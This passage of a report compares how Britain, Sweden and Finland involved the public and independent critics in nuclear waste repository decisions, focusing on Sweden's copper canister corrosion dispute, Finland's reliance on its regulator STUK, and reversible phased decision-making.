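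The evaluators also thought the 31 short studies behind the shortlist had "in the end" been adequate for eliminating weak options, although consultants had written them quickly and reviewers pointed out significant omissions. They considered the comparison of the shortlisted options valid and useful, but noted that the members' overall judgment influenced the outcome more than the scores did.

Another weakness was the shortage of people willing to argue against disposal. Fewer representatives of environmental groups, and fewer of the specialists they recommended, took part than CoRWM might have hoped. Some fields had few or no established counter-experts. Other critics stayed away, perhaps because they thought the process too narrow or feared being misrepresented. The evaluators thought that recruiting academics earlier might have helped somewhat. Inviting critics therefore does not give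 lay people a fair view of a dispute if few critics have the time, money or inclination to attend.

### What happened to the caveats

CoRWM had asked the government to treat its recommendations as a package. In October 2006 the government accepted most of them. Ross Finnie, Scotland's environment minister, said "We accept CoRWM's recommendations" on geological disposal of the waste and the need for safe interim storage, according to IEMA (2006), a professional body for environmental managers. His sentence included no qualifier like "within the present state of knowledge".

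Others shortened the advice in a similar way. In the Greenpeace blog post *Bury it deep under the carpet*, bex (2006) wrote that CoRWM had recommended "deep geological disposal", and called it "deep dumping". In an article for students, Sutcliffe wrote that disposal should be "the end point", with robust storage until then. The government's web page for the report describes disposal as "the best available long term solution", a stronger phrase than the committee's "approach". Supporters and opponents could both leave out the caveat and still report the choice accurately.

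Most of these summaries still mentioned storage, probably because the country needed stores whatever happened to the repository. The phrase about present knowledge was easier to drop. CoRWM had not specified which research result would make it reconsider disposal, so a minister could leave the phrase out without changing anything the government had to do.

The warning about new power stations was also easy to disregard. In February 2007, Greenpeace won a court case over the government's consultation on energy policy, which covered the management of radioactive waste. According to Sutcliffe, the judge called the consultation unfair because the government had provided insufficient and "misleading" information.

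Even the committee's successor, CoRWM, shortened the advice in its work programme for 2025. It recalled that the 2006 committee had called disposal the best available approach and recommended moving towards it "as soon as practicable", but it left out the condition in the original sentence that progress should be consistent with developing and maintaining public confidence.

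## Paying critics and testing their claims in public: Sweden's copper dispute

CoRWM struggled to find specialists who would argue against disposal in front of its panels. Sweden tackled the same problem by paying for criticism. Since the 1990s the government has let municipalities, and later environmental organisations, examine SKB's plans using some of the fees that reactor owners pay into the nuclear waste fund. Even *Model or Muddle?*, a sceptical account of Swedish waste policy, credits the funding system with much of what the country has achieved. The hardest test of this arrangement was a dispute about whether the copper canisters would corrode in oxygen-free water.

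### Oskarshamn builds its own expertise

Oskarshamn, a municipality of about 26,000 people on the south-east coast, already had nuclear reactors and the store for all of Sweden's spent fuel. In 1992 SKB announced that it also wanted to build a plant there to seal the fuel in canisters. The council asked the government for money to study the plans. From January 1994 it could draw up to 2 million kronor a year from the fund, according to *Stakeholder involvement in Swedish nuclear waste management* (2007), a report from the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM). The council hired long-term advisers, including some who had worked for SKB or for the nuclear inspectorate.

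In 1995 the government extended the offer to every municipality that let SKB do a feasibility study, a first look at whether a repository could go there. Residents of Storuman, a northern municipality that later voted no, had come to see their administration as supporting SKB's study rather than reviewing it independently.

Oskarshamn took 17 months to accept a feasibility study. Ten young politicians formed a youth group, which organised public meetings and a vote among older schoolchildren in connection with a debate between SKB and anti-nuclear campaigners. When the council agreed to the study in October 1996, it insisted on the right to approve the programme and to leave afterwards. It then set up six working groups on subjects such as long-term safety and social issues. Each group had five or six people, led by a councillor and advised by an outside expert. The groups had to learn the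 subject, pass on what they learned to the council and residents, and put the municipality's own questions to SKB and the authorities.

Oskarshamn Municipality has summarised this "Oskarshamn model" in a short list of principles. The public and the environmental groups are resources, the regulators are "our experts", and both SKB and the regulators need "stretching", which means questioning them hard enough to make them rethink. A small municipality could check only a fraction of SKB's calculations itself. It relied on the regulators to check the rest, and it questioned them because it needed to know how well they had done so.

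Östhammar, the other candidate, accepted its feasibility study within four weeks and monitored it through a group of party representatives and four civil servants. It gave local associations no formal role, but it used fund money to support meetings by a local group of critics, Opinion for Safe Disposal, and also supported a small group in favour of the study. Few residents found the subject pressing, and according to SSM's study, neither group noticeably changed the level of local debate.

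By 2014 three national environmental organisations were also receiving money from the fund. *Public Involvement and Participation in Site Selection for Spent Nuclear Waste* (Berggren and Persson, 2014) reports that one of them, MKG, had its own experts. Marie Berggren, who worked for Östhammar, and Rolf Persson, who worked for Oskarshamn, describe the critics as a resource. In their experience, people who ask whether a repository is safe want to know whether the system seems sound and whether they can trust the experts. They also point out that lay people make the final decision on safety, because elected politicians make it. Some experts thought that members of the public needed a certain level of knowledge to take part, like golfers who need a certificate to play. Berggren and Persson considered that attitude a threat to progress.

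The municipalities also had a legal right to veto the repository. The government could override a veto only if no other municipality seemed likely to accept the repository. Proceeding without local consent was therefore hardly feasible, according to the *Nuclear Waste State-of-the-Art Report 2004* (2004) by KASAM, the government's advisory council on nuclear waste.

### Hearings designed to avoid a fight

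In 1996 two authorities that later merged to form SSM started RISCOM, a research project on making nuclear waste decisions more transparent. In the RISCOM model, outsiders should be able to test whether a developer's claims are true, whether they are legitimate (fair and acceptable to society), and whether the developer is authentic, meaning that its actions match its stated role. Andersson, Wene and colleagues (2003), in *Design and Evaluation of Public Hearings for Swedish Site Selection*, explain that nuclear specialists had often hidden value judgments in seemingly objective investigations. They use "stretching" to mean questioning by outsiders that challenges the developer's internal discussions and leads it to reconsider its goals and methods.

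The two authorities used the model to design hearings in February 2001 for the municipalities that had hosted feasibility studies. They knew that public hearings are often criticised because experts sit on a stage above the audience, few citizens get to speak, and opponents who want to win avoid conceding anything. They therefore gave the disposal method and the choice of sites a day each. Participants moved between plenary sessions and small groups to discuss the method, and questioned SKB about the sites in a format closer to an inquiry. Local politicians, municipal officials and SKB helped plan the hearings.

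The project's summary on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, reports high involvement and stretching "without a too adversarial set-up". SKB was a partner in the project, so this is partly a self-assessment. To keep the hearings manageable, the organisers had also accepted the results of three decades of earlier decisions. Participants could question SKB's choice of method, but those decisions already favoured it. The copper dispute later reached a much more adversarial setting, where the critics made more progress.

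### Does copper corrode without oxygen?

SKB's case since 1978 has been that the canisters will last for more than 100,000 years. Copper corrodes in the presence of oxygen, but deep groundwater contains almost none, and the copper and the surrounding minerals soon use up the air left behind by construction. Pure water can still react with copper very slightly:

2Cu + H₂O ⇌ Cu₂O + H₂

The reaction produces copper oxide and hydrogen, and it stops once the hydrogen reaches a certain pressure. Strömberg, Calota and colleagues (2023) explain in *Assessment of canister degradation for the encapsulation of spent nuclear fuel* that, according to established data, a billionth of a bar is enough. All four authors took part in SSM's review of the canister.

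In 1986 Gunnar Hultquist, a corrosion researcher at KTH, the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, reported that copper in oxygen-free water gave off hydrogen. Other laboratories tried and failed to repeat his result over the next few years. In 2007 Hultquist, Peter Szakálos and another colleague reported new experiments that suggested a hydrogen pressure of about a thousandth of a bar, a million times the established figure. They proposed that the copper was turning into a hydroxide, CuOH, instead of the oxide.

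The KTH group also left copper in pure water in two flasks for more than 15 years. One flask had a palladium seal, which lets hydrogen through, and the other had a platinum seal, which does not. The copper corroded more in the flask with the palladium seal, as expected if escaping hydrogen keeps the reaction going. Sceptics suspected that oxygen had leaked in.

SKB responded by supporting further experiments, including one at Uppsala University. *SSM's external experts' reviews of SKB's report on supplementary information on canister* (Scully, Hicks and colleagues, 2019) contains several separate reviews of the results, written for the regulator. John Scully, an American corrosion scientist, and Timothy Hicks, a British consultant, found that sensitive equipment had not detected hydrogen above background levels, that air had spoiled some of the tests, and that nobody had reproduced the high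 pressures. They acknowledged that many measurements were close to the instruments' detection limit. Szakálos and Christofer Leygraf, another KTH researcher, disagreed in a separate review for SSM. They cited theoretical calculations that supported a pressure of about a thousandth of a bar, whereas Scully and Hicks thought theory did not support the formation of CuOH.

Lay people could not settle a dispute like this, but they could ask how much copper would disappear if the KTH researchers were right. Hedin, Johansson and colleagues (2019) used the critics' data to calculate the loss in *Supplementary information on canister integrity issues*. Hydrogen can leave a repository only slowly, through clay and rock, so the reaction would remove about 1 mm of the 50 mm copper shell in a million years. Scully and Hicks accepted the figure as a pessimistic upper limit. Szakálos and Leygraf did not,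 because they believed corrosion also took place inside the metal and could get through the shell within a few hundred years.

### Copper from the Äspö tunnels

SKB had buried copper in clay in its research tunnel at Äspö and retrieved pieces of it, which provided evidence from conditions closer to those in a repository. In the LOT experiment, SKB kept heated copper in bentonite clay for up to 20 years. When it published the 20-year results in 2020, critics argued that the corrosion proved that copper reacts with oxygen-free water.

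SSM compared the copper from the 20-year experiment with pieces from earlier LOT tests that had lasted only a few years. If water without oxygen had kept attacking the copper, the 20-year pieces should have lost much more. The damage was similar, and the corrosion products were the kind that forms when oxygen is present, so SSM concluded that air trapped at the start had caused the damage. Strömberg and colleagues also report fairly convincing signs that sulphide, a corrosive form of sulphur, had begun to attack the copper in part of the 20-year experiment. SKB already considered sulphide the most serious threat.

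Another disagreement concerned copper from a full-size trial at Äspö. Szakálos and Hultquist reported in 2013 that, after seven years, hydrogen had penetrated a canister's full thickness and hydroxide had formed inside the metal. In 2019 SKB replied to claims of hydrogen damage by arguing that copper often contained almost as much hydrogen before a test as after it. Researchers could have narrowed the disagreement by measuring matching pieces before burial and having several laboratories analyse them afterwards.

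### Opposite advice on the same day

In 2011, SKB applied to build the repository. SSM reviewed the application under nuclear law, almost entirely in writing. The Land and Environment Court reviewed it under environmental law and also held public hearings in Nacka, Oskarshamn and Östhammar, where opponents could challenge SKB in person. In Oskarshamn, the municipality asked for clarification of the conditions SKB had proposed for the fuel store and the encapsulation plant, according to SKB's *A week in Oskarshamn with inspections*.

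On 23 January 2018 the court told the government that the repository was permissible only if SKB could show it to be safe despite uncertainty about five matters:

1. Copper might corrode through a reaction with oxygen-free water.
2. Sulphide might eat pits into the copper.
3. Sulphide and mechanical stress together might crack it.
4. Hydrogen might enter the metal and make it brittle.
5. Radiation from the fuel might make the pitting, cracking or embrittlement worse.

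The court also wanted SKB to consider how a "sauna effect" would influence pitting and cracking. In this process, groundwater seeps into the hole around a hot canister, evaporates and leaves its salts behind.

Nacka District Court found significant uncertainty about the canister, without ruling that the KTH researchers were right about copper. It started from SKB's safety analysis, about 900 pages long, in which SKB calculated that the risk would stay below the legal limit by a wide margin. The court then collected the uncertainties from the whole record, including the opponents' testimony, and identified those that SKB had not fully counted. These were minor for the rock and the clay but significant for the canister, even with that margin. SKB bore the burden of proof. The court required full evidence of safety for the first 1,000 years and would accept small uncertainties over much longer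 periods. All six members of the court agreed.

On the same day, SSM advised the government to grant permission. It accepted that SKB had more work to do on pitting, cracking and embrittlement, but thought SKB should be able to show compliance in later steps, before receiving permission to start construction. SSM could wait for this work because nuclear law divides licensing into steps, but the court had to ignore research planned for after the government's decision.

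The two bodies therefore disagreed about how much SKB had to prove by that date and about how serious the uncertainties were. A resident of Östhammar who read only the headlines would have learned that a court doubted the canister and that the regulator supported the project. Without an explanation of the two laws, the resident could easily have concluded that one side was incompetent.

SKB maintained that nobody at the hearing had presented new scientific information on the five questions. If that is correct, the critics succeeded because the court asked whether SKB had counted all the known uncertainties, not because they presented a decisive experiment.

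### SKB answers and the reviewers split

SKB published its supplement in March 2019. In November, SSM published the outside reviews, including one it had commissioned from two of the design's strongest critics, Szakálos and Leygraf. Their answers to the court's questions differed sharply from SKB's.

| Court's question | SKB's answer | Szakálos and Leygraf's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen-free water | Negligible corrosion | Corrosion inside the metal could penetrate the canister in a few hundred years |
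| Pitting | Excluded, but a related form of local corrosion is possible where the clay has eroded | Found in three experiments in Switzerland, Sweden and Finland |
| Cracking under stress | Requires more sulphide than will reach the canister | Occurs together with embrittlement |
| Embrittlement | No threat to the canister | With cracking, could cause up to 40 per cent of canisters to fail within 100 to 200 years |
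| Radiation | Negligible influence | SKB has not tested the combined effects in groundwater |

SKB recalculated the risk to include the local corrosion it could not rule out. The highest risk barely changed and stayed at about a tenth of the limit.

Scully and Hicks accepted most of SKB's case but objected to the cracking tests. In these tests, a machine slowly stretches a copper sample in a sulphide solution, typically for one to four weeks. SKB argued that the small cracks in some samples had formed only because sulphide reached the copper about ten thousand times faster than it would in a repository. Scully and Hicks pointed out that such a short test cannot detect a crack that takes decades or centuries to grow. They wanted long tests on samples that already had a crack.

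In most of SKB's other answers, the decisive factor was how much sulphide can reach the canister. Hedin and colleagues put the highest supply at 1.5 × 10⁻¹² moles per square metre per second with the clay intact, and at about 10⁻⁹ where the clay has eroded. (A mole is a fixed number of atoms or molecules.) Each mole of sulphide uses up two moles of copper, and a mole of copper has a volume of 7.1 cubic centimetres, so:

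copper lost per year = 2 × sulphide supply × volume of a mole of copper × seconds in a year.

With intact clay, sulphide would remove about 0.7 mm of copper in a million years. If the clay eroded, sulphide would eat through the full 50 mm in about 110,000 years. SKB expects such erosion in around 100 of the 6,000 holes, and only after tens or hundreds of thousands of years. These calculations assume that the copper corrodes evenly, but pits would go deeper. They still show that SKB's confidence in the copper depends heavily on the clay.

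Szakálos and Leygraf also disputed SKB's assumptions about the clay. The rock at Forsmark, the repository site in Östhammar, is unusually dry, and SKB expects most of the holes to take more than 1,000 years to fill with water. The critics argued that until then, vapour would escape through cracks in the clay into the cooler tunnel above, leaving salt that would damage the copper and the clay. SKB replied that the vapour would condense in cooler clay close to the canister, so little salt would build up. The critics objected that the experiments behind this claim lasted 21 and 90 days and used moist air instead of salty water. Scully and Hicks considered SKB's conclusion reasonable but wanted a clearer explanation of why salt had collected near a heater in a Swiss field experiment.

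The critics expected salt to destroy 395 canisters in the wettest holes within 300 years, and another 989 within 1,000 years. For the least wet of these holes, they mistakenly assumed that 5.3 litres of water a year, about 1 per cent of it salt, would leave half a kilogram of salt a year. The correct figure is about 50 grams. The mistake overstates the salt build-up in these holes about tenfold, though it does not disprove the sauna effect. Counter-experts' calculations need checking too, and few residents would have had the time to do it.

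### If every canister leaked

SSM also calculated what would happen if every canister had already failed when the repository closed, leaving only the clay and rock to contain the waste. The highest yearly dose to the most exposed people came to around 1 mSv, which Strömberg and colleagues describe as close to natural background radiation.

This is probably the most useful figure in the dispute for a worried resident, because it puts a limit on what is at stake, whoever is right about copper. It is less than half the world average background dose, but about 70 times the dose that corresponds to Sweden's risk limit, so a repository that performed this badly would not meet the legal limit.

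SKB's 2019 supplement included a similar case, in which every canister fails very early, and the calculated risk was roughly at the legal limit. The two results differ so much that the calculations probably rest on different assumptions about how canisters fail and how people are exposed. Lay readers who saw both results would have needed an explanation of the difference.

In a separate calculation, SSM assumed that the clay had largely eroded in every hole and that sulphide concentrations were high. Only a handful of canisters had failed after a million years, because 60 per cent of the holes have no connection to a water-bearing crack and most of the others have little flow. Szakálos and Leygraf predicted both early canister failure and damaged clay, but neither of SSM's two cases combined them.

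### What Östhammar knew when it voted

During the feasibility study in the 1990s, the municipality had sent an information brochure to every household, including the owners of summer cottages, and arranged meetings with SKB and the regulators. In 2013 it held a "dialogue tour". All but one of the parties on the council had said residents should vote in a referendum if SKB chose Östhammar. The municipality planned one for early 2018 but called it off after the court's statement. Oskarshamn's council approved the encapsulation plant in 2018, after following SKB's plans for more than twenty years. In SKB's *A welcome decision in Oskarshamn*, its chief executive said the vote showed confidence in the company's work.

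Östhammar's council approved the repository in October 2020 by 38 votes to 7. By then, councillors could read the court's objections, SKB's answers and the conflicting reviews. SSM had concluded that copper's disputed reaction with oxygen-free water was highly unlikely to matter. Parliament had also dealt with the court's other condition, on long-term responsibility, by making the state rather than Östhammar ultimately responsible for a repository after it closes.

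However, the council voted without a referendum and before SSM had reviewed the 20-year samples from Äspö. It also voted without knowing the detailed environmental conditions, because the court would set them only after the government had approved the project. Östhammar Municipality (2024) still lists among its principles that it wants the conditions "stated clearly before we make our veto decision".

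After the vote, SKB announced that, after 40 years of research, disposal was "now fully investigated" and that the project would bring around 19 billion kronor in investment and about 1,500 jobs. The first claim went further than the regulator, SSM, whose specialists later wrote that new problems could still emerge and that long-term research had to continue. A council can reasonably approve a project knowing that problems may emerge and research must continue, but residents who had heard that the investigation was complete would have reason to feel misled if a new problem appeared.

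One problem had already appeared that neither the court nor SKB had listed in 2018. In 2021 a master's student at Aalto University in Finland reported that cast iron became harder to deform after earlier stretching and ageing. Critics suggested that this could make the canister's iron insert weaker under load. SSM replied that the effect would matter only if two large earthquakes hit the same canister position, which it considered very unlikely, but still recommended further study.

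### Approval, permit and first works

The government took another 15 months after the council's vote to decide. It asked SSM for further advice, including on the Äspö samples, and in 2021 it separated the decision on expanding the fuel store from the one on the repository. In *Why is Sweden's government sacrificing its democratic tradition on nuclear waste?*, Bilbao y León and Lindberg of the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, called the separation a political game. They had a point that the plans for the store and the repository belonged together. But after inviting scrutiny of the canister for years, the government could hardly ignore the newest samples.

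The government approved the repository in January 2022. The court granted the environmental permit in October 2024, and SKB began surface works three months later. As of mid-2026, SKB still needed SSM's approval to excavate into the rock.

### Local trust and the remaining questions

Despite the open dispute, Östhammar's council gave SKB its consent by a large majority, less than three years after a court had publicly doubted the canister. That does not mean the dispute created trust. SKB and the nuclear power station are two of the largest private employers in Östhammar, residents had lived with reactors since 1980, and the council had welcomed SKB's feasibility study before the dispute became prominent. No similar municipality went through the same process without funded critics, so nobody can separate the critics' influence from the effect of jobs and familiarity. Opinion surveys can add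 some evidence, since the vote records only the decision of 45 councillors.

Berggren and Persson had argued years earlier that people underestimate the regulator's role, and the vote fits their account. SSM consistently judged the canister good enough for the project to proceed, and the municipalities regarded the regulators as their experts. If SSM had sided with the court in 2018, funding for critics might have helped stop the project instead of delaying it. In Finland, the regulator settled the same question with much less public argument.

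The dispute changed the technical work. SKB studied the clay's long dry period in more detail, added a form of corrosion to its risk calculation and carried out new radiation studies. Strömberg and colleagues say the debate contributed useful insights, although they found no convincing argument that the canisters would fail far sooner than SKB claims. According to the regulator, municipalities and environmental organisations helped define the questions and requested further investigations (Pettersson, 2025, *Development and implementation of stakeholder engagement strategies from a governance perspective*). This influence on the questions and research is better evidence of stretching than high attendance at a hearing.

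The critics did not get everything they asked for. In 2019 Szakálos and Leygraf complained that SKB had produced no new study of how the sauna effect influences pitting and cracking, and no test that combined radiation with these processes in groundwater. Some gaps in the evidence exist whether or not the critics' predictions are right. The long cracking tests that Scully and Hicks wanted would take years. SSM recommended more radiation tests because the existing ones used pure copper, while the canisters' copper will contain a little phosphorus. In an experiment that SSM commissioned, pits tended to form in pure copper but not in copper with phosphorus, and the researchers could not explain why. The result favours SKB, but an explanation would make it easier to rely on for 100,000 years.

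## Relying on a trusted regulator: Finland

Finland plans to bury its spent fuel in almost the same copper canisters as Sweden, but most Finns have heard little about whether the copper might corrode. One reason is that Eurajoki, the west coast municipality that hosts the repository, consented in January 2000, seven years before the KTH researchers published the experiments that revived the copper dispute. By then Eurajoki could no longer withdraw its consent, and the question went to the nuclear regulator, STUK, which most Finns trusted to answer it.

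### Eurajoki says yes

In the late 1990s, when Posiva was considering four municipalities, a new law required it to carry out an environmental impact assessment in which residents could comment on the plans. *Healthy mistrust or complacent confidence?* (Lehtonen, Kojo and colleagues, 2021) describes the assessment, which ran from 1997 to 1999, as exceptionally long and participatory. It also reports that Posiva had already focused on Eurajoki and Loviisa, the two municipalities with nuclear power stations, because it expected little resistance there.

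The assessment did not decide anything, because the decision fell under a separate law, the Nuclear Energy Act. Litmanen, Kojo and colleagues (2017), in *Does technical risk dialogue entail socioeconomic valuation?*, cite a study by Strauss that concluded the assessment channelled citizens into a smooth administrative procedure with no real influence on the outcome.

Meanwhile, the Vuojoki working party met 21 times between January 1998 and January 2000 to negotiate what Eurajoki would gain from the repository. Researchers could read its minutes only after a Supreme Administrative Court decision in June 2006. Residents could question Posiva about safety during the assessment, but they had no similar access to the negotiations over local benefits.

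On 24 January 2000, after assurances of safety and an agreement on the benefits, the council approved the repository by 20 votes to 7. Jalonen (2014) later listed the reasons in a presentation. People were used to nuclear facilities and had benefited from them, the plants had run well and created trust, and the repository would bring jobs. Councillors voted according to their own opinions, not party lines, and the Green Party had never existed in Eurajoki. These are understandable reasons for trusting a nuclear company, but a reactor's good record is little evidence of how copper will behave over 100,000 years. In a 2008 postal survey of residents, men and better-off people were more likely to accept the repository than women and poorer people.

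The government then had to judge whether the repository was "in the overall interest of society", as the Finnish Government's *The decision in principle by the Government on 21 December 2000* (2000) describes. Parliament ratified the government's favourable decision in May 2001 by 159 votes to 3. One member abstained and 37 were absent, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Finland approves world's first waste site*. The magazine expected the vote to help clear the way for a fifth reactor, although the government denied any link. Parliament had rejected a new nuclear plant in 1993, and the unsolved waste problem was a major reason.

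The decision in principle did not license any construction, but Lehtonen and colleagues write that many people took it as proof that Finland had solved its waste problem. STUK and Posiva regarded the political phase as over and the remaining steps as technical. In Sweden, by contrast, Östhammar kept its veto until the government was ready to decide, so the municipality still had a reason to follow the copper dispute.

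### Ten years of written reviews

Finnish specialists did discuss copper. Posiva published a research programme every three years, and STUK reviewed it with help from outside experts. Litmanen and colleagues read these documents, together with STUK's review of draft material for the construction licence.

| Review round | Posiva's position | Response from STUK and its reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 2003–2004 | The evidence supported a canister life of more than 100,000 years, but more research was needed | One reviewer noted that no other industrial product had to last so long; others thought Posiva had minimised numerous concerns |
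| 2006–2007 | Research supported the canister as safe and feasible | Posiva had paid too little attention to early failure through slow deformation or cracking |
| 2009–2010 | Cracking was unlikely, though some uncertainty remained | STUK wanted more work on copper in pure oxygen-free water, glacial meltwater and badly made canisters |
| 2012–2013 | Posiva listed how it would deal with earlier comments | STUK rejected the programme and accepted it only after Posiva had added to it |

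Some of these questions closely resemble those the Swedish court raised in 2018. But in Finland, STUK put them to Posiva in technical documents, so few residents would have known that the regulator had found the company's evidence incomplete.

STUK's request about oxygen-free water came in 2010, three years after the KTH researchers' new results, and Posiva and SKB shared much of their research. Finland therefore probably benefited from Swedish criticism that its own public hardly followed. This makes the Finnish case a poor test of whether a regulator could have found the same weaknesses without outside critics.

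Litmanen and colleagues worry that years of close contact gave STUK a partly consultative role, helping the project forward as well as judging it. They acknowledge that their evidence is mixed, because STUK became more critical as the licence decision approached. They had only the official documents, not the minutes of meetings between the two organisations, which would show any excessive closeness more clearly.

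The public could comment on the construction application in 2013, but Kojo, Kari and colleagues report in *The critical Swedes and the consensual Finns* that civil society organisations hardly took part. The ministry held one public event, in Helsinki, at very short notice, and none in Eurajoki. Unlike Sweden, Finland did not pay municipalities or environmental groups to review the plans and had no independent advisory council on nuclear waste. It did have a research programme independent of the developer, which Sweden lacked. But in 2010 the research centre VTT banned its researchers from making public appearances that could harm its customers, which could easily have discouraged specialists from voicing doubts.

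### What newspaper readers learned

The copper dispute was public. Kemia (2013), a Finnish chemistry magazine, reported Peter Szakálos's complaint that SKB and Posiva had applied for licences before they knew exactly how copper would behave. He suggested a pause of 10 or even 20 years. General newspapers gave such criticism much less space.

Kojo and colleagues compared 342 news articles and letters to the editor published from 2008 to 2015 in two leading newspapers in each country. The table covers the news articles.

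| Share of news articles | Finland | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly negative in tone | 28% | 55% |
| Mostly negative, among articles on specific safety issues | 30% | 67% |
| Gave industry a voice | 61% | 66% |
| Gave non-governmental organisations a voice | 6% | 24% |
| Gave members of the public a voice | 1% | 3% |

Industry was prominent in both countries' coverage, but Swedish readers were four times as likely to find a non-governmental organisation in it. This difference in who spoke matters more than the difference in tone, because a negative article is not necessarily well informed and tone alone does not show that Swedish readers understood the risks better.

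Lehtonen and colleagues examined 135 articles on the repository in *Helsingin Sanomat*, Finland's largest newspaper, from 2005 to 2018. Only a few mentioned uncertainty about copper corrosion. In December 2012 the newspaper reported the Swedish findings along with Posiva's answer that the test conditions differed greatly from those in a repository. It gave far more coverage to Posiva's refusal to take waste from Fennovoima, a rival nuclear company, so its journalists were willing to report on conflict between the companies.

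In 2018 *Helsingin Sanomat* also relayed Posiva's assurance that neither an ice sheet nor a warmer climate would affect conditions underground. In its 2009 research programme, Posiva had considered how glacial meltwater might carry oxygen into the repository and corrode the copper canisters. Later work may have reduced that concern, but "will not affect" is a much stronger claim than "we have studied the effect and expect the canisters to survive it". Readers who heard only the assurance would not have known that there was a possible effect to study.

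Letters to the editor give some idea of what lay people wanted to discuss, since members of the public wrote 73 per cent of the Finnish letters in the comparison. Three quarters of the letters addressed safety in general, and a quarter discussed importing or exporting waste and national responsibility. In a later analysis of Finnish and Swedish newspapers, Kojo found that news articles largely left out future generations, while the letters concentrated on justice between generations. Some Finnish letters, however, implicitly gave less value to people in the distant future.

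### Doubt inside the safety case

The anthropologist Vincent Ialenti did fieldwork among the Finnish safety case specialists in the years around Posiva's 2012 construction application and described it in *Deep Time Reckoning* (2020). The specialists he met used studies of the Greenland ice sheet to think about a future ice age at Olkiluoto, the repository site, and looked at existing Finnish lakes to imagine the lakes that will form there as the land slowly rises. They knew that no single comparison was exact, so they relied on several, and they did not treat their models as certain forecasts.

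Many people shared the work, and one group used another's results as its starting figures, so each specialist had to trust calculations they could not fully check. Some knowledge also belonged to individuals. Colleagues still talked about an influential expert, whom Ialenti calls Seppo, years after his death, and his absence reminded them that the century-long project would outlive everyone working on it.

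Ialenti thought outsiders could learn from this patient way of thinking about distant time. His account is good evidence that the specialists took doubt seriously, though as an anthropologist he could not establish whether their corrosion estimates were right. It also suggests that the confident newspaper coverage was a missed opportunity, because the specialists could have explained to the public how they worked with imperfect comparisons.

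### The operating licence

STUK's review continued after the government granted the construction licence in 2015. Head Topics' *Finlandia* (2026) puts the regulator's work on the project since 2000 at more than 250 person-years. That is equivalent to nine or ten people working full time for 26 years, which is more than any municipality or citizens' panel could do.

Posiva applied for an operating licence on 30 December 2021, and the ministry asked STUK for its opinion by the end of 2023. In 2024, STUK said that Posiva "has not completed the materials necessary" for the safety assessment, according to World Nuclear News' *Licensing of Finnish repository further delayed*. The ministry moved the deadline to the end of 2024, then to the end of 2025, and finally to June 2026.

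Posiva was also still changing the design. It replaced the clay in the original plan with another material, and STUK had to examine how this affected long-term safety. STUK explained in its *Statement on the operating licence for a nuclear waste final disposal facility* that Posiva had to describe in detail even the smallest changes. Posiva wrote in its annual report for 2025 that the process had "progressed fairly well" apart from "small delays". STUK's opinion came more than two and a half years after the first deadline.

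On 4 August 2026 STUK concluded that the repository met the safety requirements. It proposed licence conditions that would require further safety work, including an earlier periodic safety assessment, an updated safety case and additions to some of the disposal plans, World Nuclear News reports. STUK's project manager, Antti Tynkkynen, said that Posiva would have to learn from its first experience of running the repository and develop its safety further if necessary.

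The government granted the licence on 22 October 2026. It runs until the end of 2070, and Posiva must complete the first periodic safety evaluation within ten years. Posiva plans to bury about 3,300 canisters, at most 60 a year. Even at that rate, it would have buried fewer than a fifth of them by that evaluation, and several hundred would remain when the licence expired.

Before disposal can begin, Posiva has to finish commissioning the plant that seals the fuel into canisters and test the equipment underground. STUK must then inspect the whole facility and confirm in a separate decision that it is ready to operate. In August, Posiva was aiming for readiness by the end of 2026, but after receiving the licence it said it had no exact timetable, according to dpa-AFX's *Finnische Regierung gibt grünes Licht für Atommüll-Endlager* (2026).

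### Earned confidence or too little scrutiny?

On a favourable reading, Finland dealt with the copper question sensibly. Most lay people cannot judge a corrosion experiment and have other things to do, so they can reasonably rely on a regulator that has the expertise and is willing to refuse a weak application. STUK's rejection of the 2012 programme and its long review of the operating application suggest that it was willing to delay the project, even if it never stopped it.

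In surveys, 82 per cent of Finns, both nationally and locally, trust STUK as a source of information. Eurajoki's council relied on STUK almost completely. In 2013 the chairman said that if STUK considered the plan safe enough, the municipality would take the same position. Oskarshamn also relied on its regulators, but it paid advisers who could question them. Eurajoki's approach was cheaper and calmer, but if STUK had overlooked something, the municipality would have had little chance of noticing.

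Lehtonen and colleagues distinguish trust, which rests on believing that someone shares one's values, from confidence, which rests on experience of how something has performed. Finns had good reason to be confident in STUK's supervision of reactors, but nobody had comparable experience of a repository. Accepting STUK's judgment on copper therefore required more trust than one might infer from the smooth approval process.

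They offer two interpretations of the calm Finnish coverage. *Helsingin Sanomat* may have failed as a watchdog and encouraged trust that nobody had properly tested, or scrutiny may be quieter in a high-trust country, where constant suspicion could damage institutions that work well. Their study of newspaper articles cannot settle the matter, but they consider the second explanation less likely, mainly because Sweden is also a high-trust society, and its newspapers, municipalities and environmental groups examined nearly the same design much more critically. Finnish culture alone therefore cannot explain the difference. Funding, the timing of the veto and the openness of the licensing process probably contributed too.

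Neither reading shows that the Finnish canister is unsafe or that STUK reviewed it badly. The concern is that the public had few ways to tell a careful review from a careless one while it was under way. Lehtonen and colleagues warn that Finnish trust could prove fragile if an unexpected technical problem emerged. People who had never heard that STUK and Posiva disagreed about the evidence might then conclude that both had hidden the problem, even if STUK had been asking about it for years. STUK could reduce that risk without asking lay people to judge the chemistry. It could publish a short list, in plain language, of the questions it considers open and the results that would change its mind.

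## Taking decisions in steps, with a right to stop

In 2000, Eurajoki's council gave up its right to refuse a repository, before STUK and Posiva had argued over most of the evidence on copper. NWMO's plan for Canada, adaptive phased management, also ends with the fuel deep in rock, but it spreads the decisions over as long as three centuries, and NWMO promised to build only where a community was willing. Few lay participants can judge whether a canister will last 100,000 years, but many more can judge whether anyone could still remove it if something went wrong in year 80, who would pay, and who could order it.

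### What it is worth to be able to go back

The value of waiting can be put into a short sum. Suppose that keeping a full repository open for another century costs 1 billion dollars, and that removing the waste would cost 5 billion while the tunnels are open and 25 billion after closure. All three figures are invented. If p is the chance that people discover a fault serious enough to take the waste out, keeping the tunnels open saves money when:

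p × (25 − 5) > 1, which means p > 5 per cent.

Nobody can calculate p, the probability of a serious fault in a repository, but a citizens' panel can discuss whether it is greater than one in twenty. The panel can also ask mining engineers about the other figures, which engineers understand far better than the next ice age.

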